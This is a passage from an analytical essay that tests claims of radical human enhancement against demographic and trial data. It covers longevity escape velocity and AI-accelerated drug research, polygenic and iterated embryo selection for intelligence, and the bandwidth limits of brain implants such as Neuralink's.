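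According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, an American man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average, and a man of 61 has 21.04. Medicine must therefore add nine months for his remaining life expectancy to be no lower at 61 than at 60. The drop is less than a full year because the average at 60 includes men who die before 61.

| Age (US men, 2023) | Years left | Years left one year older | Medicine must add | Increase needed in years left |
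|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47.50 | 46.60 | 10.8 months | 1.9% |
| 60 | 21.79 | 21.04 | 9.0 months | 3.6% |
| 65 | 18.12 | 17.41 | 8.5 months | 4.1% |
| 80 | 8.50 | 7.97 | 6.4 months | 6.6% |
| 90 | 4.11 | 3.80 | 3.7 months | 8.2% |

De Grey stated the same condition in terms of death rates. In the American table, a man's risk of dying within a year is 1.1 per cent at 60, 5.6 per cent at 80 and 15.9 per cent at 90, so it doubles about every eight years. If medicine halved the death rate at every age every eight years, his risk would stay the same as he aged. De Grey calculated that if this halving began and continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

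The arithmetic is sound, but the argument needs medicine to succeed many times in a row. A lifespan of 80 years has to increase by 30 per cent ten times to pass 1,000. If each new generation of therapies has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, the whole series has about an 11 per cent chance. De Grey would put the later chances higher, because he expects research to intensify once people see that the first therapies work. He also thinks that engineers could keep refining his seven therapies without any new conceptual breakthrough. But the damage that would kill people at 150 may be quite different from the damage that kills them at 85, and nobody has lived long enough for researchers to find out.

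### Kurzweil's four months

Kurzweil claims that research now gives people back about four months for every year they live, and will give back a full year by 2029, according to 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*. He has used that date since at least March 2024, when, according to Ta Nea's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026), he supported it by citing the speed of the Covid vaccine and the promise of simulated biology. By July 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) was reporting a date of around 2032. Kurzweil doesn't promise immortality, since people would still die in accidents, and in Fortune he limited the early benefit to "the most diligent and informed people".

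A man of 60 needs less than a full year of added life expectancy each year to reach escape velocity, but four months is still a little under half of what he needs. At 90, ageing shortens a man's remaining life expectancy by only 3.7 months a year. If medicine were adding four months a year at that age, 90-year-old men would already have reached escape velocity, which they haven't.

Four months a year is also more than the gains demographers have measured. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied life expectancy at birth in 450 regions of Western Europe. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, it rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the yearly gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. To reach four months, they would have to more than double for men and more than triple for women.

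One or two good years wouldn't establish that Kurzweil was right. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which reproduces the national figures for 2021, gives a man of 60 another 20.41 years. The 2023 table gives a man of 62 another 20.29. He lost only 0.12 years of remaining life over those two years, whereas he would have lost 1.41 if death rates hadn't changed. This was nearly escape velocity, but it happened because the Covid pandemic was fading, and such a recovery can't continue for decades.

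According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2009, claiming that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

### Life expectancy at birth and at 65

The best-known evidence against radical life extension is a 2024 study in *Nature Aging* by S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues. According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024), the researchers tracked death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries whose people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), Hong Kong and the United States. In the eight countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy at birth rose by 6.5 years on average, or 2.7 months a year, and the gains mostly slowed. The researchers concluded that radical life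 extension is implausible in this century unless somebody slows biological ageing.

Olshansky has argued for a limit on life expectancy since 1990, when he put it at about 85 years, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. In November 2026 he dismissed longevity escape velocity as "voodoo demography", according to 24 Kanal's report on an interview in Popular Mechanics.

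His study measures life expectancy at birth, though, while escape velocity concerns people who are already old. As he explains in the American Federation for Aging Research's *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, life expectancy at birth is the average age that newborns would reach if today's death rates never changed. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life and saving an 80-year-old adds about nine, so the measure rises quickly while a country is getting rid of childhood infections and slowly afterwards. It could stall because more young people die of drug overdoses, even while medicine for the old improves.

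The figures for older people are no more encouraging. The Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024) shows that American men's life expectancy at birth rose from 61.4 years in 1940 to 75.8 in 2023, a gain of about 2.1 months a year. Their remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 11.9 years to 18.1, a gain of only 0.9 months a year. Medicine and everything else that improved these older men's health together supplied about a tenth of the 8.5 months a year they need for escape velocity.

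Researchers still disagree about whether there is a ceiling on longevity. Bonnet and colleagues found that the slowdown in Europe was mostly in regions that were already behind, and was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. In the 10% of regions where people live longest, life expectancy at birth still rose by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that longevity can keep increasing. They may well be right, but a steady gain of 77 days a year doesn't help Kurzweil's case much, because it is less than a third of what a man of 60 needs.

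William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, has a better objection to Olshansky's conclusion. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), he points out that nobody was treating ageing itself between 1990 and 2019, so the record can't show what treating it would do. Olshansky concedes this in his proviso about slowing ageing. His data are strong evidence that ordinary medicine won't produce escape velocity, but the case for escape velocity has always depended on a new kind of medicine.

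### How little it adds to cure one disease

Ordinary medicine treats one disease at a time, and someone who survives a heart attack can still die of cancer the following year. Because the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, it soon climbs back to its earlier level even after a very large cut in death rates. The table applies four cuts to American death rates for a man of 60, assuming that each cut stays the same at every later age.

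| Cut in death rates from age 60 | Years added | Years of ageing offset |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (the effect of semaglutide in one trial) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 25% (somewhat more than all cancer deaths) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 45% (roughly all deaths from heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's) | 5.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8 |

If doctors cured every cancer tomorrow, the man would get perhaps two extra years. By about age 63, his remaining life expectancy would have fallen back to what it was before the cure, and medicine would need another success of the same size to raise it again. Peter Attia MD's *Lifespan extension* reports a similar finding from Olshansky's team, that Japanese men would need 9.5 per cent fewer deaths at every age to gain one year of life expectancy.

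Stopping the death rate from rising with age would extend life far more than curing diseases one by one. Bostrom calculates the effect in a 2026 working paper, which NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* summarises. If a person's yearly risk of death stayed at 0.07 per cent, about that of a healthy person in their early twenties, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. The calculation shows, though not as a forecast, that nearly all the possible gain depends on whether anyone can slow or reverse ageing.

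### Evidence that ageing can be slowed

Researchers can clearly extend the lives of some animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longevity research, reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Mair explains that mice that eat 20 or 30 per cent fewer calories live longer and get cancer and heart disease later. About a dozen drugs also extend the lives of mice, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Rises In Life Expectancy Have Slowed Dramatically, Analysis Finds*.

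The best-tested of these drugs is rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted kidneys. In 2009, three American laboratories jointly reported that it extended the lives of mice even when they first took it at 600 days old, which is well into middle age. The age at which 90 per cent of the mice had died rose by 14 per cent for females and 9 per cent for males. In 2025, a European team combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, and extended the lifespan of mice by about 30 per cent.

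These effects are real but fall far short of what de Grey expected. In 2004 he predicted that researchers would probably treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice within ten years if they had about $100 million a year. Nobody gave his programme that much money, so the forecast never had a fair test. But more than twenty years later, no published experiment has come close to trebling remaining life. In the 2009 study, females given rapamycin lived about 30 per cent longer after treatment began, whereas trebling would require a 200 per cent increase.

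The same percentage may not carry over to people. De Grey himself argued that longer-lived species respond less to starvation, and may gain no more time in absolute terms than short-lived ones. For a mouse that lives two and a half years, a 30 per cent gain is about nine months. A person who would otherwise live to 80 would gain 24 years if the percentage carried over, but only about nine months if the absolute gain did. Monkeys are a closer comparison, but the evidence from them is mixed. Restricted diets lengthened life in one of two long American studies of rhesus monkeys and not in the other. The comparison groups in the two studies ate different diets, which may explain the different results.

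De Grey's hopes for repairing the damage of ageing, rather than slowing it, now rest largely on partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Full reprogramming is dangerous in a living animal because cells that lose their specialised identity can form tumours. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on only briefly, or leaves one out, and aims to make a cell younger without erasing that identity.

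In a 2024 experiment by the company Rejuvenate Bio, very old mice that received three of the genes lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 weeks for untreated mice. Their remaining lifespan doubled, but because they were already 124 weeks old, their total lifespan rose by only about 7 per cent.

In January 2026, American regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in patients with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. Doctors inject the three genes into the eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches them on. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated from the rest of the body. The trial mainly tests safety, and even if every patient's sight improved, the results would not show whether the treatment extends lifespan. Gefen described most longevity research in mid-2026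 as still limited to cells, animals or preliminary human studies, often aimed at a particular disease.

Extending life in this way would mean treating most of the body. The cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, a co-author of *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, doubts that anyone can strike the right balance in so many kinds of cell without serious side effects. This is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but different organs probably need different doses, and a treatment that made one cell in a billion cancerous would be useless in a body with tens of trillions of cells.

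### Can advanced AI supply the missing progress?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most influential version of the argument from AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to 150, and that people could reach escape velocity from there.

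Amodei's statements in 2026 are mostly about disease. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes a video in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In another video he is less definite, suggesting "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". Torres opposes radical enhancement and accuses Amodei of hiding his support for it behind talk of cures, but the quotations are useful whatever Amodei's motives are.

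These forecasts could come true without bringing escape velocity. Heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's cause about 45 per cent of American deaths, but eliminating all three would add only about five years to a 60-year-old man's life expectancy, unless the cures worked by slowing ageing.

Amodei's figure of 150 years has weaker support. He wrote that doubling lifespan would be "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that increase came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, a gain that can't be repeated. Peter Attia MD reports from Olshansky's study that preventing every death before 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy in the longest-lived populations. It would add about four years for American men, who die young more often. Since 1940, the remaining life expectancy of American men aged 65 has grown at a rate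 that would add about 7.5 years over a century.

The same figures also suggest the best case for Amodei's argument. Since 1940, progress has been about a tenth as fast as escape velocity at 65 requires, so a tenfold speed-up would nearly reach it. His forecast is therefore about the right size if the speed-up continues and applies to everything that lowers death rates, including trials and getting treatments to patients. Some of the past gain came from people giving up smoking, which AI can't speed up in the same way.

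Amodei also argues, without relying on the trend, that a much longer human life doesn't seem to break any biological law, since some animals live far longer than people and drugs already extend the lives of rodents. This is evidence that radical life extension is possible, but it doesn't show how many steps remain.

### What AI can and can't shorten

AI can shorten the search for a drug by proposing which protein to target, designing molecules that might work, and predicting which of them will be toxic. Better software can also choose suitable patients for a trial and analyse the results within hours. But the slowest remaining steps limit how much time this saves overall. If AI cut five years of laboratory work to nothing but left seven years of trials and approval unchanged, a drug would arrive after seven years instead of twelve.

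The record of AI-designed drugs fits this picture so far. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. It found a candidate in about 18 months, but then needed almost three years of human trials to get a first result from patients. In the 12-week trial that produced this result, which had 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug helps patients live longer.

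In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 trials, which mostly test safety, had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, and companies may have chosen easier targets, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at identifying which biological process to change. Identifying that process is hard for ageing, because researchers don't agree on what causes it.

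Later results are mixed. In 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, gave up on a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer observation failed to confirm an encouraging trend in the scans. The same year, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that its developers had found with extensive computer modelling, had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. Today's AI systems are much more capable than those used to design these drugs, so the success rates may already be out of date, though the time spent in trials is less likely to be.

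Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A trial of a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and less time. Suppose a treatment halved the death rate of 80-year-old men. In a one-year trial with 1,000 men in each group, about 56 untreated men and 28 treated men would die, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. If the treatment cut the death rate by only 5 per cent, each group would need about 120,000 men for an equally clear result in a year.

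A powerful treatment would lower death rates long before anyone had lived an extra 20 years. So Olshansky is right that trials must count deaths from every cause, but he goes slightly too far when he says, in 24 Kanal's account, that a claim of 20 extra years needs people who have actually lived them. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, an optimistic podcast page on longevity, cites the semaglutide trial, for example, in which the drug reduced deaths from all causes by 19 per cent over about 3.3 years. The trial had over 17,000 participants, all with heart disease and excess weight.

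A short trial still can't show whether the benefit lasts or whether the treatment causes harm ten years later. This matters especially if healthy people would take the treatment from middle age, when few of them die in any given year. In Kurzweil's example of the Covid vaccine, Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, but testing and manufacture took up most of the ten months he mentions. The main trial produced a result in under four months only because so many people were catching the virus, and the effects of ageing appear more slowly.

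### Measuring ageing without waiting for deaths

Researchers could avoid waiting for the outcome they care about by using a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for it. Amodei suggested that reliable markers of ageing might be the most important missing tool, because they would let researchers test a treatment in months. The leading candidates are biological clocks, which estimate how fast a body is ageing, often from chemical marks on its DNA. Mair thinks they are already good enough to test whether a person is ageing faster or slower than expected.

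An ageing clock can predict death in untreated people without showing whether a treatment works. Grey hair is a fair guide to age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Similarly, people with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise it. In a trial of 15,000 patients, the drug raised HDL by 72 per cent, but 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 people not taking it.

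The clocks also disagree with one another. In a two-year American trial, healthy adults who ate about 12 per cent less aged 2 to 3 per cent more slowly according to one clock, but two others showed no clear change. To find out which clocks to trust, researchers need to see which ones respond to at least one treatment known to extend human life by slowing ageing, and identifying that treatment requires counting deaths. AI could probably build better clocks from the same blood samples, and large trials like the one of semaglutide could help to check them, but researchers would still have to count deaths at least once.

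If a clock is validated, later treatments could be tested much faster, and the argument from AI would be considerably stronger. This could happen in the 2030s, but that timing makes escape velocity by 2029 or even 2032 very unlikely. If the forecast applies to whole countries, it will be easy to check. Death rates among older people would have to halve every eight years, so national statistics would show them about a third lower within five years of the start. The forecast will be much harder to check if it applies only to the most diligent and informed people, who already live longer than everyone else.

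## Raising human intelligence with genetics and brain implants

A treatment that made people cleverer would be quicker to test than one that made them live longer, because an intelligence test takes only an hour or two. But nobody has found a drug that raises the intelligence of healthy adults by much. Most proposals for radical gains instead involve choosing or changing the genes of future children, or connecting brains to computers.

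### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors often transfer them to the womb one at a time. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what this could do for intelligence. They thought that selection by itself would probably not change society drastically within 50 years, but that it could bring very large changes if scientists learned to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. The expected gain from choosing the top embryo, compared with picking one of the same couple's embryos at random, is:

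gain = i × r × s

- i is how far the best of n embryos should lie above their average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). It is 1.54 for 10 embryos.
- r is the predictor's accuracy within families, meaning the correlation between predicted and actual IQ among siblings. Its square is the share of the differences between siblings that the predictor explains.
- s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. It is 15 points in the whole population and about 10.6 among siblings, if half of all the variance lies within families.

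Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With s at 10.6, r is then 0.71, and the predictor explains half of the differences between siblings. No existing predictor explains nearly that much. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the technology, writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that current scores explain 4.9 per cent. Based on a large study of siblings, he estimates that an ideal score of this kind could explain at most 14 per cent. With 10 embryos and a current score, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.22 × 10.6, or 3.6 IQ points.

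| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 4.9% | Gain if it explains 14% | Gain if it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

The last column matches the gains that Shulman and Bostrom published for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. Using more embryos and improving the predictor both soon bring diminishing returns. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by only 63 per cent, and a predictor that explains four times as much of the variance only doubles it.

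Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, got similar results from theory, simulations and real genetic data. They expected the top-scoring embryo to be about 2.5 IQ points above average, a figure that assumes five embryos, according to Medical Xpress (2019). In large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Genetic scores are less accurate for intelligence than for height. Even with an expected gain of 3.6 points, the chosen child has about a 36 per cent chance of scoring below the average for the couple's possible children.

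Even these figures assume that the best embryo becomes a baby. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen calculated a gain of about 3 points from 10 embryos with the best score available in 2016. When he used records from two groups of IVF patients to account for small numbers of eggs, abnormal embryos, failed implantations and miscarriages, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Current scores would raise these gains only slightly. Younger women who produced more eggs would gain more, but the typical IVF patient has only about five embryos to choose from.

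### What the companies claim

Companies now sell such scores to parents. According to a reader's comment at the online magazine Aporia, one company, Herasight, had a calculator on its website that showed a gain of about 7 points for the best of 10 embryos, assuming it implants. By the formula above, its predictor would have to explain about 18 per cent of the differences between siblings, which is more than Gusev's upper limit. The company could still be right, because the tests behind large genetic studies are often short and unreliable, and a predictor may predict a person's true ability better than it predicts one noisy test result. Before accepting the higher figure, though, outsiders would need to test the predictor on siblings whose data were not used to build it.

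Supporters and critics of embryo selection disagree less about the size of the IQ gain than their language suggests. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by supporters, estimates a gain of about 6 points from choosing among 10 embryos and 11.5 from choosing among 200. Gusev, a critic, also gets 6 points for 10 embryos, but he presents it as the most that an ideal predictor could achieve. He compares it with the typical 8-point difference between one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart.

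Actual gains will also depend on what parents want. The hosts of *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight on diyhpl.us, discuss why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents who also select against diseases will usually give up some of the gain in intelligence.

Nobody has yet measured the effect of polygenic embryo selection in adults, because the first baby whose parents used a polygenic score was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling. Another review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, reports that professional societies have warned that fertility clinics should not use the scores yet.

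Small average gains could still matter to a society, because they greatly increase the number of very high scores. If everyone in a generation gained 6 points, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145. If only 5 per cent of parents used the technology, the number would rise by about 12 per cent. Branwen doubts that IVF will ever account for more than about 10 per cent of American births, because it is so onerous. Even so, a 6-point gain isn't radical enhancement. On Chalmers's figure, average IQ scores have risen by that much every twenty years.

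### Many rounds of selection

To get radical gains, Shulman and Bostrom look to a second technology. In iterated embryo selection, which EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* traces to a 2009 proposal by Shulman, a laboratory would:

1. Choose the best of a group of embryos by polygenic score.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
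4. Repeat the process, and transfer an embryo to a womb only after the last round.

Each round would take months instead of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of 10 embryos would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. Diminishing returns would reduce the gain by an unknown amount. These limits again assume that the predictor explains half of the variance. At 3.6 points a round, ten rounds would add 36 points even without diminishing returns.

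The estimates also assume that genetic effects are additive, meaning that each variant raises or lowers IQ by a fixed amount, whatever other variants the person has. This describes ordinary differences between people fairly well, but it may not hold for an embryo at the end of ten rounds, which would have a combination of variants that no human has ever had. IQ also has little meaning at such extremes. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195, so an IQ of 230 would be a sum of predicted effects rather than something psychologists know how to measure.

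Animal breeding provides the best reason to expect large gains anyway. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders more than quadrupled the growth rate of meat chickens, far exceeding the range of the original birds. So selection can push a trait a long way before favourable variants run out. But the fast-growing birds are prone to leg disorders and heart failure. Breeders could at least see such problems in each generation and select against them. In iterated embryo selection, no one grows up between rounds, so errors in the predictor would accumulate unseen.

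There is good reason to suspect such errors. Gusev describes a study in which variants associated with higher intelligence in the people who carried them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Gusev takes this as a sign that the scores contain biases nobody understands, not that the genes work in opposite directions. A bias that reduces the gain by a point or two in one round could reduce it by much more over ten.

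Selecting for intelligence could also change other traits. Branwen expects most of these side effects to be good, because variants linked to higher intelligence also tend to be linked to less disease. But that evidence comes from people within the normal range, so we can't infer from it how a brain would develop after thousands of unusual genetic choices at once.

### Editing many genes

Editing would change an embryo's variants directly, so parents would not have to hope for a good combination. Branwen explains that it requires more knowledge than selection does. A polygenic score may rely on a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does, because the two lie close together on a chromosome. Selecting embryos with the first variant works because they usually carry the second too, but editing only the first would have no effect. Researchers would therefore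 have to identify the variants that actually affect intelligence.

They would also have to make many edits. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 60 points would take 300 edits. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, only about 5 per cent of embryos would escape it. Branwen judged that methods at the time couldn't safely make more than a few edits. Better editing tools would change this calculation, but it would be just as uncertain as with repeated selection whether the gains would add up and what side effects they would have.

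### Waiting for the children to grow up

Iterated embryo selection is not possible yet because nobody can reliably make human eggs from stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from stem cells, and some of them produced fertile pups. In 2025, a team in Oregon used a different method to make 82 human eggs containing DNA from skin cells. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for around six days, by which point clinics can transfer an embryo, but these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. A couple might have a child from laboratory-grown eggs long before anyone was willing to transfer a tenth-generation embryo, because every round in cell culture could cause more damage.

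Suppose the technique worked reliably by 2036 and each round took six months. Ten rounds would end in 2041, and the first children would be 25 in 2067. Parents would presumably want to see how some of these children turned out before using the technique widely, and waiting for that could add another twenty years. Even ordinary embryo selection in 2027 wouldn't produce adult researchers until about 2050.

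This delay makes genetics a very poor way to keep up with AI, whose developers now release several new models a year. Genetics might matter a great deal if AI stalled, as Good recognised in 1962, or if governments stopped its development for decades. Many generations of selection could plausibly produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, but this is a hypothesis, and the figure of 130 points should not be treated as a forecast.

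### The argument for merging with AI

Brain implants avoid the wait, because adults could use them. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need them to keep pace with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that the company's long-term purpose is a connection fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI", because "we have a bandwidth problem". In steps, the argument is:

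1. AI will become much more capable than unaided people.
2. A person connected closely enough to AI could use its abilities as if they were their own.
3. The main obstacle to such a connection is that fingers and voices are too slow.
4. Implants can remove this obstacle.
5. So people with implants can keep pace with AI.

The third premise is about bandwidth, the number of bits of information a channel carries per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If something other than the channel limits how fast people can use AI, a faster channel won't let them keep pace.

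### What implants can do now

Neuralink put its first implant in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications. The implant records activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands and arms, and software turns it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. Several participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person averages with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each assigned to a letter.

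Neuralink reports no serious harm from its implant. The first patient lost some of the signal when the implant's threads pulled back from his brain, but after the company made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. No regulator has approved the implant for general use.

A separate Neuralink trial aims to restore speech. Its second participant, Kenneth Shock, has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), the implant reads signals meant for his mouth, tongue and vocal cords, and a computer turns them into words in a synthetic version of his voice. The company acknowledged that speed and accuracy were still problems.

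In November, CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported that a participant in this trial had used his implant to phone his wife and give instructions to the AI agent Grok. The implant carries the same kind of request that other people type or speak, although this use of it sounds like the merger that Musk describes. Neuralink had tried the new functions with only one participant and published no figures for their speed or accuracy.

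Other groups have published more precise results. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study with two participants, one of whom typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. Zheng and Meister cite earlier implants that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. They estimate that English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess many of the letters. The table uses that estimate and five characters per word throughout.

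| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, ten imagined fingers | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

These implants are a remarkable achievement for people who can't move or speak. But none of the results shows an implant letting a healthy person communicate faster than by typing or speaking.

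Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher figure for the company's own device, over 200 bits per second. That figure comes from a test in which software used a sheep's brain activity to identify the sounds the animal was hearing. The test shows that the hardware can extract a lot of information from a brain, but it didn't measure how quickly a person could decide what to communicate.

### Is bandwidth the problem?

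Zheng and Meister think it isn't. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count only the differences that matter to a task. In typing, for example, they count which keys are pressed but not small differences in how hard.

Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on the blindfold and solved it in about seven. A cube has around 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. His hands did very little during that time. If fingers were the main limit, people should take in information much faster when they don't have to use them. Rates in memory contests are similar. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per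 second, and the record holder for memorising strings of ones and zeros about 5.

The figure depends on the task and the method. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though the study behind the speech figure made less allowance for how predictable speech is. Angle puts the human limit below 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics. Even that limit would allow only about a fivefold gain over a good typist.

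Musk might reply that these tasks only measure what people do, and that their inner life is much richer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that the measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, and calls its size an empirical question. But an implant that read more of that activity would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, or actions they had begun to prepare and then cancelled. The person would still have to select and confirm what they mean, and that step may be slow however many electrodes the implant has. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a much faster inner life the "Musk illusion". They suggest that because we could think any of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though we could think them all at once. This explanation is speculative, but the cube and card results are still good evidence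 against the third premise.

The brain hardly needs a faster input, since the eyes already send it up to about 100 million bits per second, by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Jiang disputes some enthusiasts' hope that implants could write skills directly into the brain. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else wouldn't make him a pianist, Jiang argues, because her skill depends on her particular hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might still speed up learning through practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add purely factual knowledge, but a healthy person can already ask an AI for facts.

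### The same benefits without surgery

Bostrom objected more broadly in *Superintelligence* that most of what a healthy person could gain from an implant is available from devices outside the body, which carry no risk of infection or bleeding in the brain and are much easier to upgrade. Each brain also represents ideas in its own way, so two brains, or a brain and a computer, can't simply exchange thoughts like files. The thoughts would have to be translated, and language already does that.

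Zheng and Meister write that companies spent decades on implants that sent camera images to blind people's eyes, yet every patient remained legally blind. A phone can instead describe the scene aloud, which needs only a few bits per second. They were too pessimistic about implants for patients. In a trial published in 2025, a newer retinal implant helped 26 of 32 people with a form of macular degeneration read more letters on an eye chart. But this implant restored some of the sight that patients had lost, and Bostrom's objection is about people whose eyes and hands already work.

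A faster channel would help such people only a little. Suppose an engineer works with an AI in ten-minute cycles. The AI works for nine minutes, and she spends 40 seconds reading and deciding what to do next and 20 seconds typing instructions. If the AI became infinitely fast, each cycle would take a minute. An implant that made her typing instantaneous would cut this to 40 seconds, so she would get through one and a half times as much work. She would spend those 40 seconds reading and deciding, which the implant wouldn't speed up.

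She could save most of those 40 seconds by letting the AI choose for her, but she can already do that with a keyboard, and the speed would come from the AI rather than from her. To keep up with the AI while still making the decisions, she would need an implant that sped up her own judgement, which no trial has attempted. That would mean changing or replacing the brain tissue that does the thinking, which is closer to building a new mind in hardware than to improving the connection between a brain and a computer. Results so far support implants as a treatment for paralysis and perhaps, much later, as a modest convenience for healthy people.

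## Uploading human minds

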